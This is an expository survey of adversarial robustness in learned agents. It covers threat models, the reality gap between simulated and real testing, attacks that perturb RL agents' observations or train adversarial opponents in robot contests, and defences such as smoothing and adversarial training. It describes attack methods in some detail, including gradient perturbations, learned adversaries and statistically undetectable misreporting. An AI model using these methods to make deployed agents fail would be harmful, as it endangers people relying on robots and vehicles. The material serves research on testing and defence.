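# Adversarial robustness of learned agents in simulation and in the real world

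## What counts as an attack and which inputs a simulator allows

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research on it has concerned image classifiers, which take one picture and return one label. An agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action, observes what has changed and chooses again, often thousands of times in a run. Examples include Go programs, legged robots, driving systems, robot arms and language models that operate other software. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. A learned agent acquires its policy through training, and nobody has written down what it will do in every situation.

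Many attempts to make learned agents fail take place in simulators, programs that compute what the agent would observe and how its surroundings would respond. Corso, Moss and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that the systems are often too complex for a formal proof of safety and that real-world testing during development can be too dangerous. Cars would also have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to demonstrate a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026). However, simulation leaves out many situations that occur in the real world and adds some that do not.

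### From a stop sign to a threat model

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists a well-known attack in which altered images led a vision system to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. An attacker could cause the same error in a car by changing the camera image inside its computer or by putting stickers on the sign. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on vision into digital ones, which change pixel values, and physical ones, which change things in the world such as signs and lights. Both may produce the same wrong label, but an attacker using stickers needs access only to the street.

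The example also shows why an attack success rate needs a definition of success. The rate is the share of attempts in which the attack has its intended effect, and counting misread signs gives a different measure from counting cars that drive through the junction.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial input broadly as one "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The input need not look odd. The NIST glossary's definition is narrower and requires a modified sample. This suits image classifiers better than agents, since an opponent in a game can cause an agent to make mistakes without modifying anything.

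A threat model specifies what the attacker is trying to achieve, what they know and what they may change. The attacker may want one particular error or any error. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the internals of the system under attack, called the victim. In a black-box attack, they can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. What the attacker may change matters most here, and Gilmer and colleagues describe a range of rules for it. Under the strictest, the attacker receives an ordinary input and may alter it only in ways that no human could notice. A looser rule permits visible changes that preserve the content. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture heavily to get past an automatic copyright filter, because viewers will tolerate it. Still looser rules let the attacker build an input from scratch, provided that it looks unsuspicious or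 carries some required content, and the loosest allows any input. Gilmer and colleagues complained that papers on defences mostly studied small changes without naming a real attacker who would be limited to them.

*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) defines a threat model as a function that takes a set of images and returns the set of images that the adversary may substitute for them. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a typical threat model allows each colour value to change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The resulting set is easy to compute with but is a poor description of attacks on a street. It includes countless patterns of faint noise that no camera would produce, and it excludes stickers, which change a few pixels a lot. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that a defence against small changes to all pixels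 does not protect against an attacker who rotates the image slightly.

### Reachable inputs

For an agent, the natural set to allow is its reachable inputs, the observations that can arise in its environment through the actions open to those in it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) observe in *Adversarial Policies* that pedestrians and other drivers can change what a car's camera records, but only by doing something physically possible. They cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Similarly, someone trading against a program can place orders that appear in its market data but cannot alter third parties' orders.

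An agent acts repeatedly, so an input here has to mean the whole sequence of observations leading up to a decision. A sequence can be impossible even when each observation in it is ordinary, as when a pedestrian is on the left kerb in one video frame and on the right kerb in the next. The inputs an agent encounters also depend on its policy. A car that never exceeds 30 kilometres an hour will never record the view from a skid at 100, so retraining an agent can change which inputs it will encounter.

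On one view, an agent should be harder to defeat in an environment that allows fewer inputs, because an attacker has less to exploit. Gleave and colleagues found some support for this in simulated robot contests, where their attack did worse when the attacker controlled fewer of the numbers that the victim observed. The competing view is that a simulator with limited inputs hides a policy's flaws, because no test run in it can supply the inputs that would expose them.

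Limits on a simulator's inputs protect an agent in the real world only if they also apply there. The rules of a board game bind real and simulated opponents alike, so any protection they give carries over to real games. If a driving simulator has no rain, testers can't check how the agent handles it, but the agent may still encounter rain on real roads.

### The subset argument

Write R for the inputs reachable in deployment under some threat model, S for those reachable in the simulator, and L(x) for the loss, meaning the harm that follows when the policy acts on input x. The worst-case loss over a set A is

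W(A) = the maximum of L(x) over all x in A.

If every simulated input can also occur in deployment, so that S is a subset of R, then

W(S) ≤ W(R).

The most damaging input in S is also in R, so the maximum damage over R is at least as large as over S.

Both expectations follow from this inequality. The agent's worst case is no worse in the smaller setting, so the worst simulated result is only a lower bound on the worst real one. The two are equal if the most damaging input remains in S, and removing thousands of other inputs then does not improve worst-case safety.

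Testers seldom try every input in S. If they try only a subset T, then W(T) ≤ W(S) ≤ W(R). Training an opponent against a victim is a search of this kind, so Gleave and colleagues describe their attack as a lower bound on how badly the victim would do against its worst possible opponent. A failure found under these conditions is firm evidence that the agent is vulnerable, but a search that finds none is weak evidence that it is robust, and weaker the smaller T is relative to R.

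A policy's average failure rate can be lower in deployment than in simulation even when its worst failure is more serious. Suppose a simulator can produce ten equally likely situations and the policy fails in two of them, while deployment can produce a thousand equally likely situations and the policy fails in five. The failure rate is 20% in simulation and 0.5% in deployment, but the worst failure in deployment may still be far more serious than either failure in simulation.

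Researchers in formal verification, who try to prove that a system can never enter an unsafe state, reverse the argument. Goubault and Putot explain in *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems* (2019) that the exact set of reachable states is generally impossible to compute for nonlinear systems, so algorithms compute outer approximations, which contain every state the system can reach. When S contains all of R, W(S) becomes an upper bound, and a system found safe over S is also safe in reality. However, some of the warnings will concern states that never arise.

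An ordinary simulator usually guarantees neither relation, because it omits some real inputs and produces others that cannot occur in reality. The lower bound then fails, since the worst simulated input may be an impossible one, which would put W(S) above W(R). A simulated attacker allowed to edit pixels, for example, has a power that most real attackers lack. Simulators for software agents have a similar problem. *SynthTools* (2025) tests a language model that simulates software tools for agents to practise on. The model's responses were correct 94% of the time, and 58.3% of the incorrect ones returned an error to a call that should have succeeded. An agent that failed because of such an error would have failed on an input that should not have occurred at that point.

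### Why simulated and real results differ

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated environment and its real counterpart. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that it is many separate gaps. They define the main ones by comparing two functions between simulation and reality: one maps the state of the world to an observation, and the other maps a state and an action to the next state. In robustness tests, simulated and real results can differ for three reasons: the inputs differ, the same mistake has different consequences, or the search for failures was incomplete.

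Simulators can give driving software very different inputs. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran driving software in a detailed simulator that supplies simulated laser-scanner readings and in a crude one that supplies the exact positions of all obstacles. The software cannot miss a pedestrian in the crude simulator, so attacks and accidents that depend on misperception cannot occur there.

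The same action can have different consequences in simulation and in the real world because simulators simplify the physics. Most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, reduce contact between surfaces to a few points or springs, and leave out the battery, whose falling voltage weakens a real robot's joints. As a result, a clumsy grasp can hold in simulation but slip in the laboratory. Training can make this worse because, as Aljalbout and colleagues warn, a policy may score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. However, some discrepancies do not affect test results. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a causal chain in which a discrepancy may change the agent's behaviour, which may then change the test result, and they ask for evidence at each step. For example, making images more realistic may not change how a car drives, while a small timing error can determine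 whether it stops before reaching a pedestrian.

An incomplete search can miss failures even in a perfect simulator. Safety engineers use the word "falsification" for the search for disturbances that make a system fail, and what they find depends on how they search. In some of the robot contests, opponents that moved at random almost never beat victims that a trained opponent beat regularly.

### A worked example

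Suppose a policy faces 1,000 conceivable inputs and fails on six, A to F. Deployment can produce A to E. Of the six, the simulator can produce only A and F, but it can also produce many inputs that the policy handles well. Testers then try every input the simulator can produce.

| Failing input | Occurs in deployment | Occurs in the simulator | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | real failure, found |
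| B, C, D, E | yes | no | four real failures, missed |
| F | no | yes | unreal failure, reported |

The testers report two failures, A and F. F is a false positive, a reported weakness that does not exist in reality. The testers miss four of the five real failures, B to E, which are the simulator's false negatives, real weaknesses that a simulated test passes as safe. If the developers retrain the policy until it handles A and F, and the retraining changes nothing else, a second complete search in the simulator will find no failures, although the deployed agent will still have B to E.

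Suppose failure A has a loss of 1, the worst of B to E has a loss of 10, and F has a loss of 100. The worst simulated loss is then 100 and the worst real loss is 10, so the simulated figure is not a lower bound on the real one. If the simulator excludes F, its worst loss falls to 1, which is a valid lower bound but not a very informative one.

The table covers only differences in the inputs, but the other causes produce the same two kinds of error. If the simulator could produce B but the simulated brakes were better than the real car's, the car would pass B in simulation, and B would remain a false negative. If the testers had stopped before reaching A, they would have reported only one failure, which would not occur in the real world.

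Lambertenghi and colleagues call the two errors false confidence and false alarms. A false alarm makes engineers look for a defect that doesn't exist, while false confidence leaves a real defect in place, which is usually worse. Stricter pass criteria reduce false confidence but also cause more false alarms.

Both occur in practice. Sorokin and colleagues sampled tests that had passed in the crude simulator and repeated them in the detailed one, where 20% failed in an emergency-braking scenario and 16% in a highway lane change. A trained classifier had predicted that the two simulators would agree on these tests. In a third scenario, where a slower vehicle cuts in ahead of the car, searches using only the crude simulator ran about 612 tests each and produced no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed, while searches in the detailed simulator found about 129 failures in 320 tests. The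 detailed simulator also only approximates a real road, so these figures compare one model with another.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) compared simulated tests with runs of a real car on a test track. Of 8 track runs of two tests that had failed in simulation, 5 were also unsafe, including one that ended in a collision. Of the track runs of tests classed as safe or marginally safe in simulation, 93.3% were safe, and the unsafe behaviour occurred only in a marginally safe test. The samples are small, and track results could differ greatly from simulated ones. One test was safe in simulation, with a closest approach of 5.85 metres, but its first run on the track ended in a very near miss at 1.94 metres.

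Running each failure in several simulators is a cheaper check than testing it on a real car. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) calls a failure valid if it appears in all three simulators tested and invalid if it depends on a particular simulator. This should remove many false positives, but it cannot test inputs that all three simulators leave out, and it may discard a real failure that only one of them models well enough to show.

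Average scores are a poor substitute for such case-by-case comparison. Aljalbout and colleagues define a performance gap as the absolute difference between a policy's expected score in simulation and in reality. That gap can be zero even when the policy fails in entirely different cases in the two settings, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore ask for paired simulated and physical runs, with counts of all four combinations of pass and fail. Of the 235 driving studies they mapped, only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement (sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes). Even those 61 did not necessarily trace how a sensor error changes safety outcomes.

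## Altering what a simulated agent observes

The oldest attacks on learned policies alter the agent's observation but not the world. In the video game Pong, for example, the adversary alters the image the policy receives without changing the actual positions of the ball and paddles. The policy chooses a move based on the altered image, and the game applies that move to the true positions.

### Gradient attacks on Atari games

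Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, took an attack on image classifiers, the fast gradient sign method, and applied it to game-playing policies. These policies were neural networks that assign a weight to each possible action. Let x be the observation, y the resulting weights and θ the network's parameters. The loss J(θ, x, y) is small when nearly all the weight is on the action the network currently prefers. Its gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attack adds to the image

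η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

The attack changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever makes the preferred action less likely. These changes add up across the input, which for these policies was four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If the network's output were a weighted sum of its inputs, the attack would shift it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

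Huang and colleagues attacked policies trained on four Atari games with three reinforcement learning algorithms. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the score by half or more. Perturbations computed on a separately trained policy usually worked too, though less well.

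Random noise must be much larger than a gradient-based perturbation to do similar damage. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) found that in Pong, noise of up to 0.02 hardly affected a policy that gradient attacks of 0.001 defeated. It also found that attacking only frames where the policy's estimate of future reward was high, about 120 per game, did far more harm than attacking every tenth frame, about 125 per game.

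### The state-adversarial decision process

Researchers usually model the environment of such an agent as a Markov decision process. The environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the next state s′ follows with probability p(s′ | s, a), whatever happened earlier. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary to this model and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each step runs as follows:

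1. The adversary sees the true state s and chooses an observation ŝ from an allowed set B(s).
2. The policy π receives only ŝ and chooses action a with probability π(a | ŝ).
3. The environment moves from the true state s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and pays the reward R(s, a, s′).

In most experiments B(s) contains every ŝ in which no number differs from its true value by more than ε. For a fixed policy, the worst-case value of a state, meaning the expected total of future rewards under the strongest adversary, satisfies

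V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The false observation ŝ appears only inside the policy, and everything else depends on the true state.

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a policy that is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that this can fail when an adversary misreports the state to the agent, because doing better from one state may mean doing worse from another. In their three-state example, the adversary reduces the normally optimal policy's reward to zero, while a policy that acts at random regardless of its observations still earns some reward.

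### Finding the best adversary by reinforcement learning

When the victim's policy is fixed, it becomes part of the adversary's environment. The adversary's action is the observation it shows the victim, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. A large penalty rules out observations outside the allowed set B(s). The adversary's problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, so reinforcement learning can search for the best adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2021) turned this into a practical attack that requires running the victim many times but not access to its internals. A neural-network adversary may miss the optimal attack, so the victim's true worst-case reward may be lower than its reward under the learned attack.

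In a simple example, an agent on a grid earns +1 for reaching a target and −1 whenever it enters a trap. The agent follows an exact table of the best move for each cell, with no neural network, and reaches the target when it is not attacked. An adversary can report the agent's position as any of the four neighbouring cells. Suppose a trap lies immediately to the right of the agent, and the best move from the cell above is to the right. If the adversary reports the cell above, the agent moves right and enters the trap. After training, the adversary repeated such misreports so that the agent kept entering a trap and never reached the target.

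The agent needed memory rather than a better image-recognition network, because the table was already flawless for an agent that knows where it is. With memory, an agent can compare a reported position with its recent moves. A planning program for problems with hidden states found a controller with eight internal memory states that earned nearly the full reward against the same adversary. That adversary did not adapt, and one trained against the new controller might have done more damage.

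### How weak attacks flatter a policy

The 2020 paper also proposed a defence, called smoothing below, which penalises a policy during training whenever it would act differently on neighbouring observations. The defence was motivated by a proof that the value lost to the best adversary is at most a constant α times the largest change in action probabilities that any observation in B(s) can cause. This bound is so loose that only experiments can show whether smoothing works. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, although the discounted total can never exceed 100 times that reward.

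How robust a policy appears depends heavily on the attack used to test it. In the 2021 tests, a smoothed policy controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose observation is a list of 11 numbers. It scored 3,705 without an attack and 3,789 under an attack guided by a critic, a network that estimates future reward. A tester who used only the critic attack would have judged the policy immune, but random noise of the same size reduced the score to 2,710, and the learned adversary reduced it to 1,076.

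Even a policy with no defence can pass such a test. In the 2020 experiments, an ordinary policy for the two-legged Walker2d scored 4,620 without an attack and at least 4,469 under three kinds of attack, but a fourth cut its score to 914. The critic attack was weak because the critic rated states, not actions. The attack searched for an observation that resembled a bad situation, but the policy could respond with an action that was good in the true state.

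*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score that does not depend on the choice of attack. At each step, a program computes bounds on the network's outputs over all observations in B(s) and lists every action that one of those observations might trigger. It then takes the listed action that the policy rates lowest. The score can be too pessimistic, because loose bounds add actions that no observation in B(s) would trigger. It also requires a limited set of distinct actions.

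### Training against a learned adversary

Early defences trained policies on attacked observations, as is common for image classifiers, but this often failed. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained a Hopper policy with attacks on half of the training steps. When tested without any attack, it scored 174, compared with 3,168 for an ordinary policy.

Their 2021 method trains an adversary and the agent in turns, starting with the adversary and keeping one fixed while the other improves. The agent therefore faces an opponent that adapts to its current weaknesses. The best versions also used a recurrent network to remember past observations.

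The table gives each policy's score without an attack, followed by its lowest score under six kinds of attack. For each entry, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. A negative score means the simulated body moved backwards.

| Simulated body | Ordinary training | Smoothing | Learned adversary and memory | Learned adversary, memory and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
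| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The full combination had the highest score under attack on all four bodies, though its lead over the version without smoothing was negligible on Walker2d. Attacks still reduced its score by 16% to 46%, and without attacks it scored lower than ordinary training on three bodies. Used on its own, the learned adversary was least useful for Ant, whose observation has 111 numbers. These results hold only for the values of ε tested, and a stronger search might lower the scores further.

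### Observations the simulator would never produce

How much these scores matter outside the laboratory depends on whether anyone could carry out the attack. B(s) usually contains many observations that are not reachable inputs. For example, the smallest Atari attacks change brightness by 0.001, but ordinary 8-bit images store brightness in 256 levels about 0.004 apart. As Huang and colleagues noted, the attacked image is therefore identical to the original once saved. No event in the game could produce such an input, so the adversary would have to change the numbers after the program had converted the image. Attacks on the simulated bodies have a similar problem, because an adversary who shifts each number separately can report a joint speed that contradicts the joint's movement.

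*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan et al., 2019) classifies twelve attacks by what the attacker needs. It lists all ten observation attacks as not physically feasible, and only an attack on the environment's dynamics, such as changing a road surface, as feasible. An attacker might edit observations by infecting the software that processes camera images or intercepting a wireless link, but someone with that much access may have simpler ways to cause a crash. Tests that alter observations therefore overstate the risk from an attacker who can act only on the agent's surroundings. They are more relevant if B(s) represents sensor error, which real robots have.

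An attacker with access to the software needs little knowledge of the policy. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an attack from 20 recorded runs of safe behaviour and practice in a copy of the task environment, without querying the victim policy. They used the recordings and practice to train a substitute policy, a model that predicts the next observation, and a model that scores how much an observation differs from those in the safe runs. At each step, the attack searches for a small change to the observation that would lead the substitute policy towards a high score, then applies that change to what the real victim observes.

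In a simulated driving task with 300 steps per run, the attack raised the average number of unsafe steps from 1.14 to 124.8 at the largest perturbation size. The attack worked about as well when it used recordings of a different policy for the same task. Smoothing was the most reliable defence, but it halved the normal score on one drone task. Training on attacked observations made that drone more vulnerable to this attack.

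Fan and colleagues also attacked a small physical robot driving on an indoor track. It left the track in 17 of 19 runs under the attack and in none of 5 runs under random noise of the same size. The attack changed 130 numbers inside the robot's software, 128 of which were a compressed description of the camera image. The researchers did not try to cause these changes by placing anything in front of the camera.

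A stricter threat model can require that the victim's observations look normal over time. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two starting states, A and B, which occur with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The victim must choose the action that suits the state, and earns 1 on average when it sees the truth. An adversary that always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the victim then sees A in 2/3 of runs and can detect the attack. If the adversary instead always lies in state A but only half the time in state B, the victim sees A in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of runs, exactly as normal, so no statistical test on its observations can reveal the attack. The victim's average reward is then 1/6, which is higher than under the detectable attack but still far below 1.

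Considering only attacks that stay within a limit on pixel changes can also leave out dangerous images. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an image generator trained on normal play to produce realistic images with a changed meaning, such as a crossing with the pedestrians removed. They tested this attack on a policy for the road-crossing game Freeway that was defended by removing noise from images. Standard attacks that changed each pixel by up to 15 steps out of 255 left the policy's score at about 29, compared with roughly 34 for an unattacked policy. The two versions of the new attack reduced it to 21.8 and 10.6. However, a realistic image does not necessarily show a situation that could arise in play, and the attacker still needs to control the input and know the true state.

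### Robustness to small perturbations and to ordinary changes

Dimming a light or knocking a camera slightly out of line takes much less access. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari policies on images with altered brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, small rotations, a changed perspective, or a shift of one or two pixels. None of these changes used any information about the policy. Korkmaz measured impact as the fall in score divided by the largest possible fall, so 1 means the score fell to the game's minimum. In Pong, every change had an impact of at least 0.96, close to the 0.995 of an optimised attack. In James Bond, the ordinary changes had impacts between 0.64 and 0.91, compared with 0.45 for the optimised attack.

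Korkmaz then tested policies trained with smoothing or with the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, which are both meant to resist small perturbations. Across a wide range of settings, these policies were more fragile than ordinary ones. A brightness offset between 3.1 and 20 made the specially trained policy collapse but hardly affected the ordinary one. There were exceptions, such as the game Bank Heist, where blur had almost no effect on a smoothed policy (an impact of 0.003) but ruined the ordinary one (0.98). One likely explanation for the general pattern is that optimised perturbations mostly add fine detail, whereas changes in brightness or geometry affect the coarse structure of the image, so training against one need not help with the other. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the conclusion that this kind of training leaves policies more vulnerable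 to natural changes.

Korkmaz describes these changes as intrinsic to the environment. That is doubtful for Atari, since the game never rotates its screen or shifts it by a pixel. But a robot's camera can rotate or shift, so testing an agent only on images the simulator produces would miss its weakness to these changes.

### Rearranging the environment

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) restricts the attacker to changes that could arise in the original environment. It uses Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup, with one policy controlling both. Before play begins, the attacker may make up to three changes by putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter or onions in an empty pot, as players can in a normal game. The attack estimates how much each placement would reduce the probability of the policy's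 usual actions, then combines the most harmful ones. It leaves out placements that often occur in the policy's own games.

In one kitchen, the standard agent's score fell from 549.5 to 4.9 when an attacker chose where objects were placed. Random placements reduced it to 23.5, so most of the drop did not depend on the attacker's choices. The agent had always started with empty counters and had learned to play well only in situations that its own behavior produced. Even the simulator in which an agent was trained can therefore produce inputs that are unfamiliar to it.

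Oikarinen and colleagues' method, which protects against small changes to the numbers in an observation, raised the score under attack in this kitchen to only 25.3 and cut the normal score to 303.5. Wang and Liu's defence first teaches the agent to act in rearranged kitchens much as it does in the usual one, then continues reinforcement learning from a mixture of starting arrangements. The resulting agent scored 612.2 normally and 247.8 under attack, so the attacked kitchens were still workable. Training from varied starting arrangements alone gave 114.1 under attack in this kitchen, but it beat the full method in two of the six kitchens when both trained the same type of agent.

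## Attacks made only of permitted moves in simulated robot contests

Unlike the attacker in the rearranged kitchens, who acted only before play began, an opponent in a game acts throughout and can respond to the victim's actions. Gleave and colleagues studied such opponents in simulated robot contests, where the attacker controls one of two robots and can affect the other's observations only by moving its own robot. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained under these rules to make one particular victim fail.

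The attacker may play against the victim any number of times and observe the victim's actions, but has no access to its network. The victim's policy stays fixed. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it. Freezing prevents retraining from introducing new faults, but it also gives an attacker unlimited practice against an opponent that never adapts.

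### Turning a two-player game into a one-player problem

A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several players. In state s, the adversary takes action a_α and the victim takes action a_ν. The function T(s, a_α, a_ν) gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and R_α(s, a_α, a_ν, s′) is the adversary's reward. As with adversaries that edit observations, the victim's fixed policy π_ν becomes part of the adversary's environment, which leaves an ordinary decision process with

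T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν) and R′_α(s, a_α, s′) = R_α(s, a_α, a_ν, s′),

where a_ν is drawn at random from π_ν(· | s). Suppose that in some state the victim steps left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. If the adversary lies down, a victim stepping left falls half the time and a victim stepping right never falls. For the adversary, lying down is then simply an action that makes the victim fall with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

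The adversary cannot calculate its transition function T_α, even if the physics is fully known, because it has no access to the victim's policy π_ν. It therefore has to learn by playing against the victim. Gleave and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, giving it a positive reward at the end of each game it won and a negative reward for a loss or a draw.

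### The contests and their victims

The contests and the victims came from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017). In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between humanoids. In Sumo, two humanoids or two four-legged "ants" try to knock each other down or out of a ring. Each robot observes the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on its body and the positions of its opponent's joints.

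Bansal and colleagues trained the robots that were later attacked by self-play, pitting each one against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. Each robot trained for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps. The adversaries trained for 20 million timesteps, or 1.5% to 2.9% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

Researchers still use these robots. *PolicyGuard* (2026), for example, uses agents from the same public release to test a defence against hidden triggers planted during training. Much of the evidence therefore concerns a small set of networks, and You Shall Not Pass has only one pre-trained runner. The simulator also gives each robot its opponent's exact joint positions. A physical robot would have to estimate them from its sensors, and Gleave and colleagues did not test physical robots.

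### Winning without standing up

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games against the runner, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. The adversary never stood up. It fell into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The adversary in Kick and Defend also won without standing.

In Sumo Humans, the adversary cannot win by falling down, because a robot that falls loses at once. It learned instead to kneel stably in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents won.

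The 86% comes from the best of five training runs. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues repeated the attack from eight starting points and got an average of about 50%. The best run is the right one for a worst-case estimate, since an attacker can train several adversaries and keep the strongest, but the average better predicts the result of a single attempt.

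Wu and colleagues raised the average to about 60% by also rewarding the adversary for moves that change the victim's next action a lot but its next observation only a little. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, instead rewarded exploration, for example with a bonus for reaching situations that the adversary's earlier policies had seldom reached. Their adversary succeeded 83.91% of the time and learned to intercept the runner much as a competent blocker would, so the runner was vulnerable to more than strange postures.

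### Blinding the victim

A fallen robot might win by getting in the runner's way or by misleading the runner through what it observes. To tell these apart, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of its opponent with a constant typical starting position and kept everything else the same, including the adversary.

| Blocker in You Shall Not Pass | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
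|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversary, so the adversary's success depended on the runner seeing it, not on physically blocking the runner. Blindness made the runner worse against the normal blocker. An ideal reasoner never does worse for having more information, because it can ignore what is useless, but the learned policy did much worse when it could see the adversary.

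Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) repeated this test in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*. Blinding the victim raised the share of games it won or drew against the original attack from 48% to 97% in You Shall Not Pass and from 45% to 97% in Kick and Defend, but only from 65% to 68% in Sumo Humans. Misleading observations therefore explain much less of the adversary's success in Sumo Humans.

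Another possible explanation is that the victims fail against any unfamiliar opponent. Gleave and colleagues tested this with one opponent that moved at random and one that applied no force to its joints. Each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. A humanoid that applies no force presumably ends up on the floor too, so lying there is not enough to topple the runner. In Kick and Defend, these opponents won 30% to 50% of games, but the goalkeeper in that game also wins whenever the kicker misses.

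The victims' internal activity supports the same conclusion. Gleave and colleagues recorded the activations in each victim's network and fitted a statistical model to those from games against a normal opponent. Activations from games against the adversary were the least likely under this model, but those from games against the random opponent were only slightly more likely. The random opponent hardly ever won in You Shall Not Pass, even though it made the victim's activations almost as unusual as the adversary did.

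### Why self-play left the weakness in place

In self-play, every training game is against an opponent that is trying to win. This would be a defence in itself if training reached a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent.

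Training can stop well short of an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose past opponents all played scissors learns to play rock every time, and then loses every game to an opponent that plays paper. The equilibrium is to choose each move a third of the time, but self-play can cycle through the three moves without settling there. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) gives two further reasons for failure: the learning algorithm may get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, or the network may be unable to represent the best policy. An agent that beats familiar opponents may still have any of these problems. The same kind of attack later beat superhuman Go programs.

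The scoring of You Shall Not Pass may be another reason the runner never learned to deal with fallen blockers. Bansal and colleagues gave the blocker 1,000 points for stopping the runner and staying upright, 0 for stopping it but ending on the ground, and −1,000 for letting it through. A normal blocker that wins 47% of games and stands at the end of every win averages 470 − 530 = −60 points. The adversary, which wins 86% from the ground, would average 0 − 140 = −140. Its strategy would therefore score lower than normal blocking even though it stops the runner more often, so self-play gave the blocker little incentive to learn it. The runner's score does not depend on the blocker's posture, and it falls from an average of +60 against the normal blocker to −720 against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues dropped the requirement to stand, which allowed their adversary to find this weakness.

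### Fifteen dimensions and twenty-four

The humanoid and ant versions of Sumo provide the study's main evidence that an agent is harder to attack when its opponent controls fewer of its inputs. Earlier research had found that image classifiers are easier to attack when their inputs contain more numbers, and Gleave and colleagues expected the same of policies. The victim observes 24 numbers describing the positions of the adversary's joints in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, where the adversary won far less often.

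This comparison supports the hypothesis only weakly, because much else changes with the body:

- An ant has four legs, so a wrong step is less likely to topple it. The same degree of confusion may therefore cost it fewer games.
- The adversary's own body has 8 motorised joints as an ant and 17 as a humanoid, which gives it fewer ways to act as well as fewer ways to be observed.
- The victims are different networks from separate training runs. Even among the three humanoid victims, all with 24 dimensions exposed, the adversary's success ranged from 45% to 88%.

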